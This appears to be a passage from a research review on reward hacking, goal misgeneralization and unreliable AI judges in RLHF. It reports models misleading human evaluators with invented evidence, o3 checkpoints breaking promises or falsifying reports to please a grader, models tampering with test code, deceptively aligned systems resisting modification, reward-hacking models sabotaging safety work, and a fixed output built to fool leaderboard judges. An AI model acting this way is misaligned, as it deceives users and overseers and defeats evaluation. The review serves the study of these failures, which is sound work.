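A policy could also learn to make wrong answers harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks with known answers. (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, who wrote it, are a different team from the one that wrote *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

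For the reading task, the team trained two policies, one against a reward model built for that task and one against a general reward model built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website that compares chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own. They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run the program.

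After RLHF, evaluators accepted more of the outputs as correct, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although correctness barely changed. They also approved more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

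Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the evaluators had not become lazier. But the arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence that readers found more convincing. Wrong programs had become harder to read and more often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. When the team instead rewarded true correctness, correctness improved and approval of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the larger rise.

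The team presented this as an unintended result of a standard RLHF pipeline, but other researchers later re-examined the code and disputed that description. In the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. The paper lists the task-specific reward model's training inputs as the question, the answers and the argument, without the passage. The policy saw only the opening of each passage during training, and the critics estimated that this was too little to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Training could teach such a policy to sound right but not to be right more often. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

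The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model on the reading task. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70% during training, whereas it had originally stagnated or fallen. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to improve, but the language model or the prompts must also have contributed to the original pattern. The critics did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming training.

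Members of the original team replied that they had left the passages out deliberately, to imitate real supervision, in which people don't have time to check a long document. They added that common training software also cuts off long inputs, and that they had never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for it. They stood by their claim but accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable.

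The dispute does not undermine the finding that human evaluators, with the passage or program in front of them, approved many more wrong outputs from these policies after RLHF. The study is good evidence that training against a judge who can't check the facts can produce answers that also fool people who can, at least when they are short of time. It is not a reliable guide to how often this happens in a well-run pipeline, and it probably overstates the effects on the reading task. The programming result is more reliable, since the critics themselves doubted that cut-off text explained most of it, but its reward came from two hand-picked tests rather than a learned model of human preferences.

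### Why behaviour alone does not separate preferences from errors

In all of these studies, the researchers had some way to tell that the labelers were wrong, such as an answer key or a list of known misconceptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without further assumptions, no algorithm can find the errors from the labels alone by learning what people want and how they fall short of it.

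They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function that represents what the person wants, and p is a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could explain that behaviour in many ways:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
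- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and the planner always picks the worst option.

A labeler who chooses a flattering but false answer could have no preference, could value flattery, or could hate it and choose badly every time. Most people would find it more sensible that the labeler values accuracy but likes flattery enough to be misled by it, but this explanation fits no better than the others. More labels of the same kind would not help distinguish between the explanations, because each one already predicts them all.

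Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that applying the razor leads to the wrong explanations. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three explanations in the list need hardly any more than that, so they are close to the simplest possible. A sensible explanation must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. And any sensible pair (p, R) is almost exactly as simple as the pair (−p, −R), in which the wants are reversed and the planner is reversed to match.

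The proofs hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but the claim that sensible explanations are much more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples, such as the difficulty of saying exactly how much a known bias affects a particular choice.

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope that an algorithm given a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

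Reward models already depend on an assumption about human error. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that labelers usually choose what they value more and that their errors are random, so it treats any consistent error as a preference. A weaker assumption is that people judge better when they have more time and information. Under that assumption, a developer can compare hurried labels with careful ones and treat the differences as errors. The reading task allowed this kind of comparison because several people without a time limit had decided which answers were correct. Similarly, a second camera angle would have shown that the robot hand was not holding the ball. This approach works only where someone can eventually find out what happened and people agree to trust the slower judgment.

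## Why a model can earn high reward without having the intended goals

A trained policy can have a different goal from the one its developers intended even if the reward is correct on every output produced in training, because several goals can lead to the same behaviour on every graded task. "Goal" here means whatever best predicts how a policy will act in new situations.

### The agent that learned to run right

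*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that earned high reward without learning the intended goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

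The reward in this experiment had no errors, but running right earned exactly as much as seeking the coin in every training level. Each reinforcement learning update depends on what the policy did and how much reward it received, so two reward functions that agree on everything the policy does in training produce identical updates. A reward for reaching the right-hand wall would therefore have trained the same agent. When two behaviors earn the same reward, which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn, and running right was apparently easier than finding coins.

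Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast this with capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new situation, one in which it pursues some reward function and one in which it is a mechanism that pursues nothing. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes its behaviour more probable than the second does. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than capability failure, because the agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

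Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Those levels would have barely lowered the training score of an agent that only runs right. If it still hit the coin by accident in half of them, it would average 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9 points, compared with 10 for an agent that always finds the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

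Variety in training helps only if it separates the intended goal from the alternatives. The original training levels differed widely in layout, but the coin was at the right-hand end of all of them. Developers have to guess which features a policy might be following, and they may not think of the right one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze instead held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Following either colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training.

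A test score can also hide the problem by making an agent look partly successful. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers saw the trained agent run straight past coins, and they thought its skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference in scores.

### Shortcuts, reward-seeking and deceptive alignment

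An agent can learn the shortcut of running to the right without knowing that a reward exists. Language models learn about reinforcement learning, graders and tests from their training text, so their goals could also involve the reward itself.

| Goal | What guides behaviour | When behaviour departs from the developers' intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What users and developers want | It does not, apart from mistakes |
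| Learned shortcut | A feature that accompanied reward in training | When that feature and the intended result separate |
| Reward-seeking | Beliefs about what the grader rewards | When the grader is absent, or seems to reward something else |
| Deceptive alignment | A different goal, which the model protects by performing well | When the model no longer expects bad behaviour to get it modified |

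*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor after release. A model that earns a lot of reward is a reward-seeker only if it has some representation of the grader that influences its behaviour.

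*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of deceptive alignment, in which a trained system has its own goal and understands that its developers would change it if it performed poorly. Such a system would perform well for as long as it needed to, then probably stop. It might also try to prevent developers from changing it, for example by exploiting weaknesses in the software it runs on.

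These categories overlap. A model may want a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. A deceptively aligned model would therefore count as a reward-seeker while people are supervising it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other variants, such as a model that wants to be deployed regardless of the reward it gets, and argues that they pose different risks.

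More varied training can fix the failure in CoinRun, but it may not fix reward-seeking. When developers add levels with the coin in other places, an agent that always runs right loses reward, and training corrects it. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward on the new tasks loses no reward, so training doesn't correct its goal.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

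Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained to maximize reward does not necessarily want reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not be about reward. For example, a person might press a button to reward an AI system each time it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the system is processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and put it away. The system may later work out that the button causes the updates, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button, and pressing it would not put any trash away.

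Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce systems that want high reward because it selects for high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that. Training also selects for everything that accompanies reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for seeking red objects.

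If Turner is right, high reward shows neither that a model has the intended goal nor that it seeks reward. Someone who expects every well-trained model to seek reward makes the same kind of inference as someone who expects it to be aligned.

Turner's trash example starts with a system that knows nothing about reward, whereas language models know the concept before reinforcement learning begins. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. But he still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a model that would rather get reward without finishing the task than finish the task without reward. He argues that almost all known reward hacking consists of finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests,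 which differs from pursuing the reward signal itself. When Anthropic gradually encouraged Claude to modify its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 model already seemed to be trying to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what the user intended, since it would tamper with test code to succeed. Turner acknowledges that researchers had no reliable way to test why an AI system took an action, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

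### A test that changes what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment designed to distinguish between some of these motives. If a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, changing that belief should change its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues trained a model further on thousands of AI-written documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader has a particular preference. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model responding to it, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour. The researchers did not state the preference in a prompt because a model might disbelieve it, or recognize a test and do what it thought the evaluators wanted to see.

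Changing only a model's belief about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts using them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style because the documents said EU law required it. The model had reasoned that the leadership must support the law.

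The final method therefore puts the grader in conflict with another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want for-loops, the longer alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each party. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, the researchers define the grader gap as

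grader gap = rate(G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate(G wants not-f, D wants f)

where G is the grader, D the other party, and the rate is the share of outputs that have feature f. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

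To combine different features, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds. A feature that appears in 95% of programs can rise by at most 5 percentage points. In log-odds, a rise from 95% to 98% is about as large as one from 50% to 73%.

The experiments tested three coding style choices that have no correct answer: whether to use comprehensions or for-loops, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop when one occurs. The parties were an OpenAI code grader, users of AI models, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation.

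### Results from an o3 training run

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run in o3's training. The run was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. To test every pair of parties, every feature and both directions, the researchers further trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, then ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

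On average, the grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints against each of users, leadership and EU law, while the gaps between those three changed comparatively little. So the model was not just becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or, because they reasoned for longer, remembered them more often. They concluded that neither explained the increase.

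They then replaced coding style with honesty. In a test called Broken Promises, the model needs a particular editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor grants access only if the model promises not to use that tool. The model can't both keep the promise and finish the task. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
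|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken promises at close to the same 87% rate before reading the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Most of the gap came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. That copy almost always kept its promise, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only this copy would probably have called it honest. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

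These results weaken Turner's case, at least for this model on these tasks. The copy that kept its promises usually abandoned the task to do what it believed the grader rewarded, which is close to the choice Turner uses to define a system that optimizes reward. But the test cannot show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake, and the model did not try to alter the reward signal. The results are also compatible with Turner's claim about what reward does during training. If a model sometimes reasons about its grader and this helps it score well, training will strengthen that reasoning too.

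### How far the grader gap can be trusted

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose motives they had reason to know. They trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users on average. The researchers attribute this mostly to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

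Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two further models that it had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The mean gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three parties opposing the grader, was much larger in these models than in the originals:

| Model | Original | Trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

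Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents did not mention cheating on tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than one specific trick.

The method has several weaknesses. The parties' preferences are fictional, and a company's leadership would not normally have a policy on quotation marks. If the documents about the grader were more believable than the others, every gap would be too large, though this would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints, since all the checkpoints were trained on the same documents. The procedure also needed extensive adjustment to give reliable results, so a small gap in another model could mean that the procedure had failed. Finally, the extra training creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more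 than its beliefs about the grader.

The study is also narrow in scope. The tests cover three points of coding style and two honesty scenarios, mostly in short tasks, and the evidence of growth comes from one training run. Because the grader in the documents checks code automatically, the study is less direct evidence about reward models trained on human preferences. However, Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models given beliefs about what reward models prefer then behaved accordingly.

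The o3 checkpoints also differ from the model that OpenAI released, which had gone through safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares the late checkpoint with the released model, including how often each reasoned about grading or oversight from outside the scenario it was in. When the task was to report readings that exceeded a limit, this reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples in the checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, the reasoning hardly changed (62.1% to 58.3%). On questions where a high score would block the model's release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even where safety training nearly eliminated misaligned actions, the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had better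 reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing its reasoning down.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

A faulty reward can also change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the fault. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models they trained to write insecure code became misaligned on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then studied whether learning to reward-hack has the same effect, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

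*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) summarizes an Anthropic experiment in which a model was first trained on factual descriptions of reward hacks, then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks where those hacks worked. The model reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage AI safety work. It would still have earned high reward on the hackable tasks, so that reward would not have revealed the misbehavior.

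One proposed explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and later training selects among them. Rewarding a model for cheating could then favour a character that cheats, along with that character's other traits. The timing of the two changes fits this explanation but does not prove it.

Inoculation prompting is a mitigation that changes the training instructions but not the reward. During training, developers ask the model to misbehave, for example by exploiting a task's tests. Cheating then counts as following instructions, and the model is less likely to cheat later when nobody asks it to. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that an intervention of this kind reduced the wider misalignment that came from reward hacking. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues warn in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common interventions can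 hide emergent misalignment. A model may pass the usual evaluations and misbehave only when its context contains a particular trigger.

The Anthropic experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to hack its reward. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model about reward hacks beforehand. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same evaluations on the o3 run and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. This does not conflict with the Anthropic result, because the o3 run had also produced very little successful reward hacking. It does suggest that a model can come to reason much more about its grader without developing the broad misalignment seen in the Anthropic experiment.

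### When good behaviour spreads

If bad behaviour can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in June 2026. They wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model create realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 subject areas. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation on standard data alone.

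The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 evaluations and got significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, a model trained only on conversations about health still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

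Training on the same conversations had different effects depending on what the reward measured. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations when the reward measured beneficial traits, but on none when it measured general helpfulness and instruction-following. A developer could not tell from a rising training score which kind of model they were getting.

The beneficial-trait training also seemed to make models harder to corrupt. When the researchers trained two models to give bad medical advice, the score of the one that had already gone through this training fell by 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, and the other's fell by 0.36. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning of any kind might account for the difference.

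Some of the improvement could come from caution, since the trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only requests that neither model refused. The model may also have learned to recognize evaluations and behave well in them. It improved on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Recognizing artificial tests is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though it may explain some of it.

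This study is the best reason not to conclude from CoinRun that goals learned in training are arbitrary. It found that rewarding good behaviour in one area can improve behaviour in areas the reward never covered. The evidence came from separate evaluations, and the training score could not have provided it. But a model that had learned that graders generally reward honesty and caution could also improve on many of these evaluations. Giving two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards would help show whether its good behaviour depends on what it expects graders to reward.

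## Reward scores mistaken for results in research and at release

Researchers and companies often use a reward score in place of separate evidence about what a model does. They publish the training reward as a result, test a model with the judge that trained it, keep whichever version scores highest, or treat an AI judge's ranking as a record of what people prefer. Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this problem objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling*. In RLHF, developers train a reward model, optimize a policy against it and evaluate the result, and each step has its own measure of success. The mismatch arises when people assume these measures rise together, so that a higher reward model score means better results in the final evaluation.

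The term comes from research on systems that learn to predict their surroundings and use the predictions to choose actions. More accurate predictions don't always lead to better actions there either, but researchers can check the outcome against a true reward from the environment, which RLHF doesn't have.

Lambert and Calandra give three causes of the mismatch between reward and model quality. Engineers habitually treat a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. Evaluations cover only some of the ways people will use the model. And developers train a reward model to predict preferences, then assume it is also suitable for optimization. Teams may even spend extra computation looking for "stable" runs in which the reward keeps rising, which makes a mismatch more likely. One of the paper's examples is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux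 process. Lambert and Calandra argue from examples and do not measure how common the problem is.

### Reporting the training reward as a result

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes the training judge's score as "guaranteed to rise", so a paper that reports only that score gives readers very little information. With image generators, anyone can see when quality falls while the score rises. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), researchers trained a generator against HPSv2, a reward model of people's preferences between images. The score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160, so the reward curve alone would have made the training look successful.

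Extra metrics help only if they measure something different from the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one generator with several different rewards and tracked many metrics. Each version improved mainly on metrics related to its own reward. With a reward from the HPS family, preference and aesthetic scores rose, while object arrangement and prompt matching became clearly worse. The two rising scores measure much the same thing, so reporting both would not have revealed the decline.

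Training rewards are even less useful for comparing runs that used different reward models. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained Alpaca-7B separately against each of four reward models of about the same size. Three annotators then compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in a public dataset.

| Reward model used in training | Policy's response better | Tie | Policy's response worse |
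|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Beaver-7B gave the highest average reward during training and Starling-7B the lowest, the reverse of their order in the human comparison. Scores from different reward models are not comparable, so this does not mean that a low reward is a good sign. But a reader who had only the four reward curves could easily have chosen the worst policy.

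### Testing a policy with the judge that trained it

Many developers now use an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. If the same judge supplies both the reward in training and the score in the final evaluation, the evaluation can't distinguish better answers from answers that merely suit the judge. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for abnormalities in medical images, calls this "circular evaluation".

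Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured how misleading it can be to evaluate a policy with the same judge used to train it. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and tested them on new prompts. Most policies trained against a judge that scored without reasoning first eventually earned the maximum of 9 from that judge. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

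A judge closely related to the training judge can also give a biased result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models trained by imitation. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on each set of answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the two copies against each other on 805 questions.

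| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge rated its own student higher. A paper comparing the same two students would therefore report a different winner depending on whether it used only GPT-4o or only Gemini as judge.

To summarize the bias, Li and colleagues calculate how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. GPT-4o's 55.1% is 19.9% above the average of 45.95%, and Gemini's 63.2% is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The mean of these two figures is 18.4%. On a second benchmark it was 28.7%, for an overall average of 23.6%. The bias shrank as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers:

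| Who wrote the student's training answers | Average bias |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

The effect almost vanished when the researchers compared students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was also much weaker, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the judges' comparisons through DPO instead of copying their answers. This setup is closer to RLHF, but it involves less optimization than a long reinforcement learning run, so the 5.2% is a poor guide to the effect of such a run.

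Judges can show this bias without recognizing their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify those answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. The bias seems to come largely from style and formatting, since it fell when another model rewrote the answers to remove those features. Telling a judge to be impartial did not reduce the bias.

A model graded by the same judge used to train it doesn't always score highest. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a small model to answer medical questions, each with a different judge. They graded the results with GPT-4o-mini, one of the five judges. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the version trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.296, behind those trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.317) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.310). The version trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below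 the original model's 0.266. It had learned to write such long answers that 97% of them reached the test's length limit. On the full test, which allowed answers eight times as long, all five versions beat the original model.

The usual precaution is to evaluate with a judge from a different model family from the training judge. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trained an AI caregiver with Alibaba's Qwen models as both the policy and the training judge, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the main evaluation judge. *MedAD-R1* used a panel of three models from different families, none of which had supplied a reward. This removes errors peculiar to one family, but models from different companies still make some of the same mistakes.

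*SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, provides figures for estimating how often two AI judges both disagree with people. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the majority of three human annotators in 9.2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 8.5%, but the two judges disagreed with each other in only 3.7%. If all three rates held for the same set of responses, both judges would have differed from the human majority on at least (9.2 + 8.5 − 3.7) / 2, or 7.0%, of them. The judges would then share most of their disagreements with people. The estimate is rough because the human audit covered 1,000 responses and the comparison between judges about 20,500.

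### Choosing checkpoints and data by score

During training, developers save many versions of a policy and have to choose one. Raychev and colleagues trained a story-writing policy that got worse in the later part of training. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge used in training rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the larger reference model fell by about 300 points. The two ratings use separate scales, so only their directions can be compared. A team that chose between these two versions by the training judge's rating would have kept the one from step 460, which the reference model rated lower.

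Testing on new prompts does not solve this problem if the same judge scores them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) supports choosing a version by its reward on prompts held back from training. That reward rose along with the training reward, which is evidence against the policy having memorized the training prompts, but not against it having learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly. The paper acknowledges that the judge's agreement with people and with other judges had not yet been measured.

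The chosen version's score is also too high because it was selected for having the highest score, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Scoring that version again on new prompts would remove this part of the overstatement, but not the judge's bias.

Developers also use scores to label or filter training data, and the next model learns the scorer's mistakes as if they were human preferences. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers prepare such data, reports that AI judges tend to favour longer responses and ones from their own model family. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on AI feedback optimizes a simplified copy of one model's approximation of human values. An error in that approximation can pass into the labels, then the reward model, then the policy.

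*Elephant in the Room* illustrates both the case for relabeling data with AI and the danger of trusting the result. Liu, Yi and colleagues examined Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, one of the most widely used preference datasets. They asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better and accepted a verdict if at least three of the answers agreed. In the training data, GPT-4's verdict matched 51,714 of the human labels and contradicted 20,938. Its answers were evenly split on 2,368 pairs. The researchers also removed pairs with identical or empty responses and 634 in which the preferred response was toxic.

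GPT-4 reversed 29% of the labels on which it reached a clear verdict. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT disagreed with one another about as often, on 27% of comparisons, so many of the reversals may be ordinary differences of opinion. The identical and empty pairs are clearly faulty, but calling the other 20,938 labels wrong would mean treating GPT-4's verdicts as ground truth.

The team then tested ten models that earlier alignment research had used as reward models, or that could serve as one, on the cleaned test data. On one set of helpfulness questions, accuracy ranged from 25% for Beaver-7B to 80% for Starling-34B. Several models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4's verdicts, so a low figure could partly reflect different preferences. However, the scores of one of the weaker models, based on GPT-J, also matched human ratings poorly.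 Liu, Yi and colleagues suspect that some impressive results in alignment papers come from researchers using unreliable reward models of this kind as evaluators without checking them.

Their own paper relies on a reward model for some of its results. They used Starling-34B to score policies, including one they trained with its smaller relative, Starling-7B. In that comparison, human ratings also placed Starling-7B among the best reward models to train with. Their evidence that the cleaned data trains better DPO models is weaker because it consists of Starling-34B's scores. Starling's developers trained it on feedback from GPT-4, so its scores may simply reflect GPT-4's preferences.

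### Leaderboards run by AI judges

Several popular leaderboards use an AI judge to rank language models. AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500 prompts) have used GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. MT-Bench has used it to grade answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. These benchmarks are fast and cheap to run, and their rankings of ordinary models are close to those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote. For Arena-Hard, the rank correlation with votes on difficult prompts was 0.967. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) calls a strong AI judge a "preference oracle".

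A high correlation across ordinary models does not mean that a high score always reflects human preference. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that gave one fixed output to every question on a benchmark, whatever the question was. The output contained no useful information, and a person would never have preferred it to a real answer. The researchers had designed it to fool the judge, and it scored higher than any verified entry at the time:

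| Benchmark | Fixed, uninformative output | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

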